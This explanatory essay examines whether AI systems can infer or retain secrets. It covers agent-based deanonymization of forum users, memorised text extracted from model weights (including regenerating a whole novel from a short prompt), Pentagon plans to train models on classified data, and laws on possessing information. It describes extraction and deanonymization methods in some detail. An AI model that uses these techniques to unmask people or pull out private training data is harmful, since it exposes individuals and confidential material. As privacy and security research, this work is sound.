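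Other kinds of inference give equally patchy results. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three imaginary chatbots, then showed it examples of each one's replies. It could identify Pangolin, which always answers in German, but it mostly failed to name the other two. An auditor would have trouble predicting such results by testing a model's knowledge. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reports that a model's ability to recall a fact is a relatively poor guide to whether it can build new facts on it. A better guide was how easily the researchers could read the fact from the model's internal activity with a simple linear formula.

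Most of these experiments prevented the models from reasoning in writing, but current systems usually do so before they answer. They can recall one fact, write it down and then look for the next, which avoids the bottleneck between layers. They still have to know which facts to recall, much as the Livermore physicists had to work out which questions to ask. An overseer can also read written reasoning, whereas nobody sees a model connect the facts if it does so during training, as in the city experiment.

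### Reading scattered posts about one person

A system that can search has an easier task, because the documents it needs to combine are in its context. The best measurements of this come from privacy research, where researchers can check the answers.

*Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as web search to carry out multi-step tasks, could identify a student. The student posts a screenshot of a conference's acceptance email with the names blacked out, and calls it a first paper. Another post praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the region the student is posting from. The conference publishes a list of accepted papers with authors and universities. Together, the posts and the list can show which university the student attends and narrow down who the student is, although no single source does so alone.

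Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer personal attributes from what people write online. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could identify the person behind an account. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a model summarise each user's posts and remove names, handles and links, then gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 users correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

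These people were easier to find than most, since someone who links to a LinkedIn page is making little effort to stay anonymous. The researchers acknowledge this and also tried a harder case. Anthropic, an AI company, had published interviews with 125 scientists after removing some identifying details, and 33 had talked about their past research. The agent suggested names for 11 of the 33. The researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not fully verify them. In the other two cases, details in the interview contradicted the profile of the person the agent had chosen.

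To find out what the language model contributed, Lermen and colleagues also built a system with separate stages. One model extracted clues from the posts, a search step found similar profiles, and another model compared the most likely candidates. They set the system to guess only when it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time. With this setting, search alone found 4.4% of the matching LinkedIn profiles, and adding the comparison stage raised this to 45.1%. An older method that used no language model found 0.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing the shortlisted candidates, which used to require a patient investigator.

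As Staab and colleagues had also observed, the models mainly make the work faster and cheaper. The researchers don't claim that the agent noticed anything a skilled investigator would have missed, but pseudonymous users had relied on nobody spending hours to trace an ordinary person.

A research agent can also give away secrets through its own searches. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) considers an agent that works with a company's private documents and looks things up on the open web. Each query may seem harmless, but someone who observes many of them can reconstruct private facts about the company. The paper proposes penalising the agent during training whenever a second model, which sees only the queries, can infer something private. A defence contractor's assistant would have the same problem, and could help an adversary piece together sensitive information without anyone intending it to.

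### From people to defence plans

Some of these results apply directly to military secrets, because members of the armed forces post online. In the aircraft carrier example, relatives' photographs were one of the four sources. At the prices Lermen and colleagues report, it would cost an analyst $5,000 to $20,000 to trace 5,000 pseudonymous accounts that might belong to a ship's crew and their families. Many accounts would be misidentified or not identified at all, but the analyst would need only a few correct matches to learn which port to watch.

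The privacy experiments are good evidence about whether an AI system can work out locations, movements and personnel, but weak evidence about plans and designs. In the experiments, the agent only had to match an account to a LinkedIn page that already existed. Questions about who is where, and when, also have a limited set of possible answers. A war plan or a weapon design isn't on any public list of candidates, so the system would have to produce it rather than pick it out. Governments also withhold the most informative pieces and sometimes publish misleading ones, which few forum users do.

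The experiments with Hacker News users also included only people who had a page to find. Lermen and colleagues point out that when few targets have a match, most guesses will be wrong. The same is true of searching for secrets. Suppose a system examines 10,000 bundles of public documents, 100 of which reveal something sensitive. If it recognises two-thirds of those 100, it finds 67. If it also raises a false alarm on 7% of the other 9,900, it reports 693 secrets that don't exist. Fewer than one in ten of the secrets it reported would be real, although it would be right about most of the bundles.

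In 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how the US military should use generative AI. At a symposium in 2024, an audience member asked its commander, Navy Captain M. Xavier Lugo, how the task force was dealing with models that combine unclassified data and unintentionally reveal something classified. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*, he had already been asked this about five times that day. Lugo said he couldn't officially call it a problem yet, but he could "theorize pretty confidently" that it would happen, since combining unclassified data was an issue before generative AI.

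Lugo told DefenseScoop afterwards that he was thinking of scattered details about operations, which together could show where a unit would be and when. He also mentioned maintenance manuals and other publications that seem harmless individually. He was concerned about how fast the models work and how much they can read. But he doubted whether anyone could trust that information a model identified as classified was in fact classified, or even real. His team was writing a guide to classification for language models, and an interagency group was working on one for the whole government.

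### Has a model derived a real secret?

No public test appears to have shown a model deriving a real military secret from ordinary documents. The nearest result is probably the identification of the nine scientists whose names Anthropic had meant to keep private. A test with military secrets would be hard to run openly, because the examiners would need to know the secret to mark the answer, and announcing a success would confirm that the answer was right. The Livermore laboratory ran such a test on people, and the details of the design they produced are still secret. A government may have repeated the exercise with a model without announcing it, so the lack of public results is weak evidence that models can't do it.

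Anyone who got such an answer from a model would also have to decide whether to believe it. GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul" when the correct answer was Ankara, because Istanbul was the more familiar city. A model could also place a missing radar at the best-known air base in the region. Some inferences are correct only by luck. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model from which researchers had tried to remove the fact that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. The model still held the facts that Bridgewater borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County. Someone could correctly guess the missing fact from these two, but the guess would be unreliable because neighbouring towns are often in different counties.

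Errors also accumulate along a chain of inferences. If a conclusion takes five independent steps and each is right 90% of the time, the whole chain is right only 59% of the time. A system may present a false conclusion as fluently as a true one, which could lead someone to attack the wrong building.

A system can make fewer errors by guessing only when it is confident. Lermen and colleagues could set their system to be right 99% of the time because they had the correct answers for many users and could see how often it was right at each level of confidence. An adversary has no such collection of confirmed secrets and would have to check each finding by other means, such as a satellite photograph of the base. A ship's position is fairly easy to check this way, but a weapon design may need a test explosion.

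The US military plans to use AI to manage a collection of the government's own secrets. In a memorandum issued in October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, within six months, of an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment, or ACME. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that, if the trial succeeds, the system will become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions. Until now, specially designated officials have made those decisions. According to the memorandum, the current procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap useful data. An Air Force notice mentions a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

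Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce misclassification but also make mistakes faster. The article also raises the mosaic effect. If the military declassifies documents more quickly, an adversary has more pieces to combine and may get them before anyone notices what they reveal together.

In principle, a system like ACME could also guard against this. No official can check a document against millions of released pages, as Quist's advice would require. A system that could search all of them might detect that the next release, combined with earlier ones, would reveal something sensitive. To do so reliably, it would need access to the sensitive conclusions as well as the harmless documents, which would make it one of the most valuable targets in the department.

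## What does an AI system keep of what it reads?

An intruder who broke into a system like ACME could look for secrets in five places: the model's weights, its context, the store of documents it can retrieve, its persistent memory, and the logs of questions and answers that an operator usually keeps.

| Place | Form of the material | How long it lasts | Who can get at it | Can someone delete it? |
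|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers that carry traces of many texts at once | As long as any copy of the model exists | Anyone who can question the model, through its answers; anyone with the file, directly | There is no separate entry to delete. The surest way is to retrain without the text |
| Context | The text itself, word for word | Usually until the session ends | The user, the operator and any outside tool that receives the text | It goes when the session ends, though copies may survive elsewhere |
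| Retrieval store | Documents and a search index | Until someone removes them | Whoever the access rules allow | Yes, if the index entries go too |
| Persistent memory | Notes, often in the system's own wording | From session to session | The user, the operator and the system in later sessions | Yes, but someone has to find every note that draws on the document |
| Operator's logs | Copies of questions and answers, sometimes with attached documents | As long as the operator's policy, a contract or a court requires | The operator's staff, and seldom the user | Only the operator can do it |

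### Four places that hold readable text

Everywhere except in the weights, the material is text that a person could read. Suppose a naval officer gives an assistant a 40-page maintenance schedule and asks which ships will be in dock in May. The whole schedule is then in the context. The assistant may write "two destroyers in dock, May" in its persistent memory, and the operator's log may contain the question, the answer and the schedule. If the officer later deletes the schedule from the retrieval store, any such note or log entry remains. A search for the schedule's wording would find the log entry but probably miss the note.

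Material can also move from these places into the weights when an operator trains its next model on old logs, which turns a temporary copy into a lasting one. An organisation with secrets therefore has good reason to ask where its logs go. TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes military versions of two commercial systems, introduced around the start of September 2026, that keep staff inputs separate from the consumer versions.

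Retrieval gives the owner of a document the most control. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* compares it to a secure room that the model enters only when necessary. Brian Raymond, who has a commercial interest in the method as chief executive of Unstructured, says in the article that analysts can retrieve only the data their job requires. The principle is sound, since software can check who is asking before it fetches a document, but the check fails if the system searches with wider permissions than the user has. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, says in the same article that too much data creates a security threat, but too little makes the tools less useful.

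### Why some passages survive in the weights

During pretraining, every text adjusts the same set of numbers, and later adjustments can undo earlier ones. Adjustments that help to predict many texts reinforce one another, which is how a model learns that "Yours" often comes before "sincerely". Learning the exact wording of a council's road notice helps to predict only that notice, so little of it is likely to survive. But a prayer that appears on ten thousand web pages produces ten thousand adjustments in roughly the same direction, so training reinforces its wording just as it reinforces a general pattern.

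This explains the general pattern better than it explains individual cases. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) write in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that researchers don't fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

Researchers usually test for memorisation by splitting a passage of training text in two, giving the model the first part (the prefix) and checking whether it continues with exactly the second part (the suffix). If it does, the passage is extractable. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses 32 tokens for each part, and Cooper, Lemley and colleagues use 50. A broader definition counts a passage as extractable if at least one prompt makes the model produce it, which is harder to test because nobody can try every prompt.

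A single attempt can mislead, because most systems choose each token partly at random and may give a different continuation next time. Many researchers therefore calculate how likely the model is to produce the whole suffix:

*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₅₀

Here *q*₁ is the probability that the model gives to the correct first token of the suffix, *q*₂ is the probability of the correct second token given the first, and so on. The product shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Even a small value of *p* can therefore be strong evidence of memorisation, provided that the suffix is long and a good guesser could not predict it.

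Extraction is known to be more likely when the text appears more often in training, the model is larger, or the prompt contains more of the text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes a book excerpt that appeared 128 times in a model's training data. Given 100 tokens of it, the model had a 71% chance of producing the next 32 exactly. The paper's models with 1 billion weights memorised less text verbatim than those with 3 billion, but they also performed worse on other tasks.

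Longer prompts can extract much more of a text from a model. With 50-token prefixes, Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved* from a large model made by Meta. With 800-token prefixes, they could extract nearly 80%. This makes a secret document harder for outsiders to extract, because they are unlikely to have 800 tokens of it to begin with, but an insider who has half of the document is better placed to get the rest.

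### Can a model recite a whole book?

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used in training. They took overlapping 100-token passages from each book, starting a new one every ten characters, which produced about 27,000 passages from *The Great Gatsby* alone. They counted a passage as extracted if the model would complete it word for word at least once in a thousand attempts.

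Most of the models had memorised very little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had retained much of *Beloved*, could complete only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection. But the amount it had memorised varied widely between books. The researchers could extract about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, compared with less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel.

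They then tried to get all of *Harry Potter* from one short prompt. They gave the model "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the book's first line, and had it continue 50 tokens at a time from its own output. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so their program supplied the next chapter heading. The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page book. It scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match, and many of the differences were in formatting. It is a question for copyright law whether a model that can do this is itself a copy of the book.

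To check that the models were not just guessing well, the researchers ran the same test on text that a model could not have memorised. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, completed only a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which had probably appeared elsewhere in its training data. The researchers also tested Llama models on four books published after the models' training ended. In one of these books, no passage other than the copyright notice and popular quotations had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being completed exactly.

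How much a model can recite depends on more than its size. When the researchers counted only passages that a model had at least a 1% chance of completing exactly, they could extract 91% of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B but only 25% from Llama 1 65B, an older model of almost the same size. Developers' choices, such as whether to remove duplicate documents, evidently make a large difference.

Commercial chatbots can reproduce long passages too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the longest nearly exact passage of *Harry Potter* that researchers obtained from each of four systems released in 2025. The passage was 9,070 words long for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 for xAI's Grok 3 and 821 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

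A typical internal report is much more like *Sandman Slim* than *Harry Potter*, since few copies of it exist. But if a report leaks and becomes famous, newspapers quote it and websites repost it, and a model trained on those pages may memorize its best-known paragraphs word for word.

### How much can the weights hold?

Models also have a physical limit on what they can retain. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured it in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) by training small models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can do better than chance on them only by storing them.

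The researchers measured storage by compression. A text counts as memorised to the extent that someone who has the model can write it down in fewer bits. With real text, they also had to exclude what any competent model would predict. If *M* is the model under test, *R* is a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, and *x* is the text, then

memorised bits = *H*(*x* | *R*) − *H*(*x* | *R*, *M*).

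Suppose a passage takes 120 bits to write down using the reference model, and 90 bits using both the reference model and the model under test. The model under test has then memorised 30 bits of the passage. Completing a sum correctly doesn't count as memorisation if the reference model can do the sum too.

Each random string was 64 tokens long, with 2,048 equally likely choices for each token, so it contained 704 bits. Morris and colleagues gave their models more and more strings until the total amount the models stored stopped rising. One model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Across models with between about 100,000 and 20 million weights, the limit was around 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

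This suggests a rough estimate for a full-sized model. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, its capacity would be

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits,

or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread evenly over the training text, that is about 0.002 bits per token, or one bit for every 520 tokens. No text could survive word for word at that rate.

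But a model doesn't have to spread its capacity evenly. Suppose recording an ordinary text takes 2 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of the language would predict. The whole capacity would then hold 14.4 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the training text but still roughly 110,000 novels. A confidential memo of 1,000 tokens would need 2,000 bits, or about one fourteen-millionth of the total. The model therefore can't remember everything it reads, but it has plenty of room for any particular document.

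The estimate assumes that a result from models with at most 20 million parameters holds for one 400 times larger, and that the model uses all its capacity to store exact wording, which it can't do if it also learns grammar and facts. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter may not be universal either, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found only about 0.8. But a passage that appears a thousand times in the training data needs storing only once. This may help explain why some of the estimates in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), which range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, are higher than the calculation would allow.

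When Morris and colleagues moved from random strings to real web text, they removed all duplicate passages. Models memorised individual passages until they reached their capacity, then relied increasingly on patterns the passages shared. With enough training text, a model was hardly more likely to complete a passage it had seen than one it hadn't, and good prediction could explain all its successful recitations. This is consistent with the *Harry Potter* result, because that book is copied and quoted all over the web, and Morris and colleagues had removed such repetition.

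### Keeping the fact and losing the wording

A model can retain what a document was about without retaining any of its sentences. Thousands of texts may report the same fact in different words, so learning the fact helps a model predict more of them than learning any one sentence would. In the City 50337 experiment, GPT-3.5 learned a fact that none of its new training texts stated.

Commercial models do the same with novels. When researchers tried to extract George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model produced text that did not count as extraction because the wording was different. But according to *Extracting books from production language models*, such text often reproduced the book's plot elements, themes and character names. A paraphrase of a war plan would be almost as damaging as a copy.

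Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts to measure how many they could hold, regardless of wording. They found a limit of about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. From this, they predicted that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a less generous estimate by Lu and colleagues, who calculated that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all of Wikidata, a large public database of facts. The two estimates cover different collections of facts, but both assume a great deal of repetition. A fact that appears only once, in an obscure document, is much less likely to be retained.

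### When a model fails to recite a text

A model that produces nonsense when an auditor asks it to complete a secret report may still have learned the report.

The auditor may have used the wrong test. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that the largest Llama 2 model passed the yes-or-no test on about 7% of passages from *The Great Gatsby*. Calculating the probabilities raised this to 21%. Tests that demand an exact match also miss copies with a few words changed. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) points out that most researchers give the model only the prefix. Their results don't show what the model would do if other text came before the prefix.

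A model can also memorise something of a passage yet be very unlikely to reproduce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages from books in its training data with those it gave to similar books it had never seen. The unseen text set a baseline, which for some books was as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token suffix. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ would be ten million times more likely than that baseline, so the model would almost certainly have memorised something of it. But someone who asked for it a billion times a second would wait about 3,000 years, on average, to see it. The researchers propose calling a passage extractable only if its probability exceeds the baseline and it is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

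Faint traces of a document are of little use to someone trying to steal its text. But if someone already has the document and can see the model's probabilities, the traces could help them confirm that the model trained on it. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a test for whether a passage had been in the training data scored 0.97 out of 1, even though the model could not reproduce any of the passages. The method works poorly on models trained on far more text than they can store, as most current models are.

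A model can also complete a passage correctly without having memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, for the next ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It was right for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but also for 1.84% of comparable passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memories were therefore predictable prose. When a test uses longer continuations and a comparison with unseen text, success is good evidence that the model memorised the passage. If the model fails, another method might still extract the text, which also makes it hard to know whether unlearning has worked.

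An auditor who cares about content should therefore ask about the facts, in several wordings, rather than ask for the text. Even then, as the experiments on joining facts showed, a model may use a fact to answer one kind of question but fail to produce it for another.

### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models from major companies were already in use in classified settings, including to analyse targets in Iran, but they could only read classified documents, not learn from them. Training would put intelligence such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

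Under the plan, an accredited data centre would hold both a copy of a company's model and the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models performed.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* summarises a warning from Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. He argued that if the whole Defense Department shared one model, staff without the right clearance could receive information they weren't supposed to have. He was less worried about secrets reaching the public, because the models would be for military use only.

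Mehta's warning follows from the difference between weights and a retrieval store. A retrieval system can check each reader's clearance before it fetches a report. A model trained on the reports uses the same weights to answer everyone, and those weights contain no labels showing which facts came from which report. The Pentagon could train a separate model for each level of clearance, but people with the same clearance are often not entitled to the same secrets, so it might need a great many models.

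The capacity estimate is also less reassuring here than it is for the open web. A million reports of 1,000 tokens each, at 2 bits per token, come to 2 billion bits, or about 7% of the capacity of a model with 8 billion weights. Pretraining would already have used much of that capacity. But a developer who wanted the model to learn the reports would probably train on them several times, and repetition makes text extractable. Military reports also mention the same units, places and equipment repeatedly, which would help a model retain the facts even if it didn't retain the exact wording.

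Since March, the Pentagon has widened the use of commercial models on its classified systems. The Associated Press's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) reported the new agreements on 1 May. Contract records in Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) show that tools now in use across classified networks grew out of prototypes that four companies agreed in July 2025 to build. As of early October 2026, no public report appears to say that training on classified data has begun. The Pentagon might well keep such training secret, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it hasn't begun.

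An event since then shows what training on classified documents would change. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon began moving its classified work to other companies' models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said in September that the move was about 90% complete. If the old models had only read classified documents, the department could keep the documents in its own storage and let the new models read them there. If it had trained the old models on those documents, it would have had to guard or destroy every copy of the trained weights, then train the new models on the same documents.

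## When does the law treat reading or keeping information as a wrong in itself?

A navy analyst who takes a secret report home and never shows it to anyone can go to prison for keeping it. Laws like this are rare, and most laws on information punish people for what they do with it, such as passing it to an enemy, or for how they got it, such as by breaking into an office. The three laws below go further, to different degrees, and legislators wrote all three with people in mind.

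| Law | What the person does | What the person must know or intend | Excuses in the text | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Code, title 18, section 793(e) | Has national defence material without authority and keeps it from the official entitled to it | Must act wilfully. For information, as opposed to documents, must also have reason to believe it could injure the US or help a foreign nation | None | 10 years |
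| US Atomic Energy Act | Acquires Restricted Data or passes it on | Intent to injure the US or help a foreign nation. For passing it on, reason to believe this will happen is enough | None | Life, or 10 years for passing it on without that intent |
| UK Terrorism Act 2000, section 58 | Collects, records, possesses or views online information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist | Must know what they have and what kind of information it contains, as the courts read the section | Any reasonable excuse, including journalism and academic research | 15 years |

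### Keeping defence secrets

Section 793, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, comes from the Espionage Act of 1917. In 1950 Congress divided it according to how the holder came by the material. Under subsection (d), someone who has a document lawfully commits the retention offence only by refusing to hand it over when an official entitled to receive it demands it. Under subsection (e), someone with no authority to have the document commits the offence by wilfully keeping it, even if nobody asks for it back and they never show it to anyone or intend to.

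Prosecutors used this against Samuel Loring Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, in the 1980s. One charge concerned satellite photographs of Soviet naval preparations, which he had sent to a magazine. Another concerned only secret intelligence reports that he had obtained and kept. A federal appeals court upheld his convictions on both charges in 1988, in an opinion by Judge Russell.

Section 793 covers material that relates to the national defence and doesn't mention classification, but courts have asked whether the government was trying to keep the material secret. In 1945 an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had sent reports on American aircraft production to Germany. He had compiled them from newspapers, magazines, catalogues and correspondence, and the court reasoned that the armed forces had never tried to withhold what these sources contained.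 Someone who infers a secret from public documents is therefore fairly safe legally, though the government could argue that it had tried to keep the conclusion itself secret.

The retention offence also assumes that the holder has something to hand over. An analyst who remembers a report can't deliver the memory to an official, so prosecutors bring these cases over papers, photographs and files. A model's weights are hard to classify because they store what the model has learned, as a memory does, but an official could take them away on a disk.

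### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information based on its subject, regardless of who produced it. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Officials read this definition as covering even ideas that a private person works out alone, which would make those ideas "born secret". This is why the Livermore beginners needed clearances to work on their own design.

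In 1979 the government tried to enforce this reading against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no clearance, had written an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, using public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government asked a federal court to stop the magazine from publishing it, partly on the basis of the mosaic effect.

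Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he found that it contained concepts that were not public and might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He thought it better to delay an article than to risk a mistake that could lead to nuclear war.

In September a newspaper in the same city published a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same material. The government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article in November. No appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret, so the doctrine rests on one preliminary ruling and the government's reading of the Act.

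Even on that reading, the Act contains no general offence of possessing Restricted Data. The government objected to Morland's plan to publish. If a model worked out a weapon concept from public physics, its answer could count as Restricted Data, but a curious user who received it would not have the intent that the acquisition offence requires. The company would face more legal risk, because it would be supplying the answer, and the Act allows the government to ask a court to stop an expected violation.

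### When viewing is enough

Section 58 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, even if the person who has it doesn't plan to commit or help terrorism. The maximum sentence was ten years until 2019, when Parliament raised it to 15 and extended the offence to viewing or otherwise accessing such information over the internet.

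The government argued that people now stream material they would once have downloaded, so the old offence missed them. Its first draft required someone to view such material at least three times. Joseph Cannataci, the United Nations expert on privacy at the time, objected that this came close to punishing thought. Parliament passed a version in which a single viewing is enough, but specified some reasonable excuses. These cover people who didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that the document was likely to contain such information, and people doing journalism or academic research. Courts can accept other excuses too. Once a defendant offers evidence of an excuse, prosecutors have to disprove it.

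The courts have narrowed the offence. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the information must by its nature call for an explanation. A bomb-making manual meets that test, but a railway timetable doesn't, even though a terrorist might find it useful. Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew what kind of information the document contained.

The same case showed that the defendant's purpose matters little. G, a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia, had collected material on explosives and said he did it to provoke the prison staff. The Lords accepted that his illness might explain his conduct but held that it did not make his excuse reasonable. Section 58 also has no exception for material that anyone can find online, in sharp contrast to the Heine case.

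### Is it fair to punish possession?

Andrew Ashworth, a criminal lawyer at Oxford, argued against offences like this in *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences* (2011). Someone who has a gun or a manual has not yet harmed anyone, and no harm will follow unless they or somebody else later chooses to cause it. Convicting people at this stage punishes them for a choice they may never make. Ashworth also objected that many possession offences require little proof of fault but carry long sentences. These offences let a criminal court convict on a guess about risk, when it would normally consider what the defendant did and meant to do.

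Defenders of possession offences reply that the state has a duty to prevent serious harm as well as to punish it. Proof of intent may not exist until an attack is under way, when the police may be too late. A manual can also pass from a harmless collector to a dangerous one in seconds. On this view, possession offences resemble the rules on explosives, which allow only people with a good reason to keep them.

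I think the preventive argument works best when the item is scarce. Taking explosives from one person leaves less for a would-be bomber, but taking one of ten thousand copies of a manual hardly changes what anyone else can read. The main remaining reason to punish the holder is that possession suggests what that person might do. Section 57 of the same UK Act already addresses that risk by making it an offence to have an article in circumstances that suggest it is for terrorism. Section 58 adds the people Ashworth worried about, whose purpose the police can't show.

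### Who would be the offender if a model read the document?

A model can't commit any of these offences because it isn't a legal person. Courts would instead look at what the developer or operator possessed and knew, since companies are legal persons and "whoever" in US statutes normally includes them.

If a web crawler collects a terrorist manual along with a billion other pages, the developer possesses an electronic record of it. Under section 58, the developer could argue that it had no reason to believe the manual was there. This excuse would weaken if a filter flagged the file and an engineer read it. If the developer kept a copy to improve the filter, it would probably argue that this purpose was a reasonable excuse, and a court might well agree. The excuse for academic research would help a university more clearly than a company that sells its model.

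Now suppose the company deletes the manual after training. The model may still be able to reproduce parts of it. Whether the company still possesses a record depends on whether the model's weights count as one. Judges have had to consider that question in copyright cases, and American intelligence lawyers have had to consider it for their own agencies.

### The intelligence agencies' rules

Executive Order 12333, issued by President Reagan in 1981, governs how US intelligence agencies collect, retain and share information, particularly about Americans. Each agency has detailed rules under the order, approved by the Attorney General. Unlike the Espionage Act, which protects the government's secrets, these rules protect people from the agencies, but both raise the question of when an organisation counts as holding information.

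In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released interim guidance for the whole Intelligence Community on AI models. It deals separately with acquiring a model, changing it and asking it questions.

- **Acquiring.** An agency that obtains a commercial model does not, in general, collect the data the developer trained it on. The answer can change if the agency is able to reach that data "in its original form", including by reverse engineering, and has the authority and intent to do so.
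- **Changing.** An agency that fine-tunes a model on protected information it has collected must follow its rules for that information, including those on use, querying, retention and dissemination where they apply. The same is true if it leaves the weights alone and connects the model to a database of such information.
- **Asking.** If a model's answer contains information that the agency doesn't already hold, the agency presumptively collects it when someone copies, saves, supplements or uses the answer.

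A bought model may therefore contain an American's home address for years without the agency having collected it. The address counts as collected once an analyst saves it. This approach is more lenient about reading than section 58. Under the Defense Department's rules, for example, information that someone views but does not save or use does not count as collected.

The test for acquiring a model is harder to apply than it looks. Cooper and colleagues recovered training data in nearly its original form by regenerating almost all of a *Harry Potter* novel from an open-weight model. An agency with the same model could do the same for that book but not for most others. It would probably still not have "collected" the novel, because it would not intend to extract it, but the answer then depends on the agency's plans as well as the contents of the weights.

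### Is learning a document different from storing it?

Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, accepts the approach to bought models but attacks the rules for models that an agency trains itself. He argues that officials wrote those rules for databases, where a document enters, stays until somebody deletes it, and leaves when somebody shares it. Training changes a model's weights but leaves no separate copy of the document in the model. Feldman concludes that the law should distinguish storing information from learning from it.

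He works through what would happen if a Defense Department agency fine-tuned a model on unevaluated information about Americans, meaning information that nobody has yet assessed for its intelligence value:

- The agency may keep such information for at most five years. If one document in the training set reaches its limit, the agency may have to discard the whole model, because nobody can reliably remove a single document's influence without retraining.
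- It may share the information only with people who need it. Since nobody can hand over part of a model, every user might need permission to see the entire training set, even if the model never reveals any of it.
- Staff need a written justification for each search of the information. Every prompt to the model might count as such a search, though the model looks up no records.

Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to give up on in-house training. They would buy commercial models whose training data they can't inspect, or connect a model to a searchable database, which keeps the documents separate from the model but may perform less well. The phrase "where applicable" in the guidance might allow a more flexible reading, but he doubts a risk-averse legal office would rely on it. In the short term, he wants an exemption for any model whose maker can show that it doesn't memorise protected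 information. In the long term, he wants the rules to depend on who can access information and what a model's users see.

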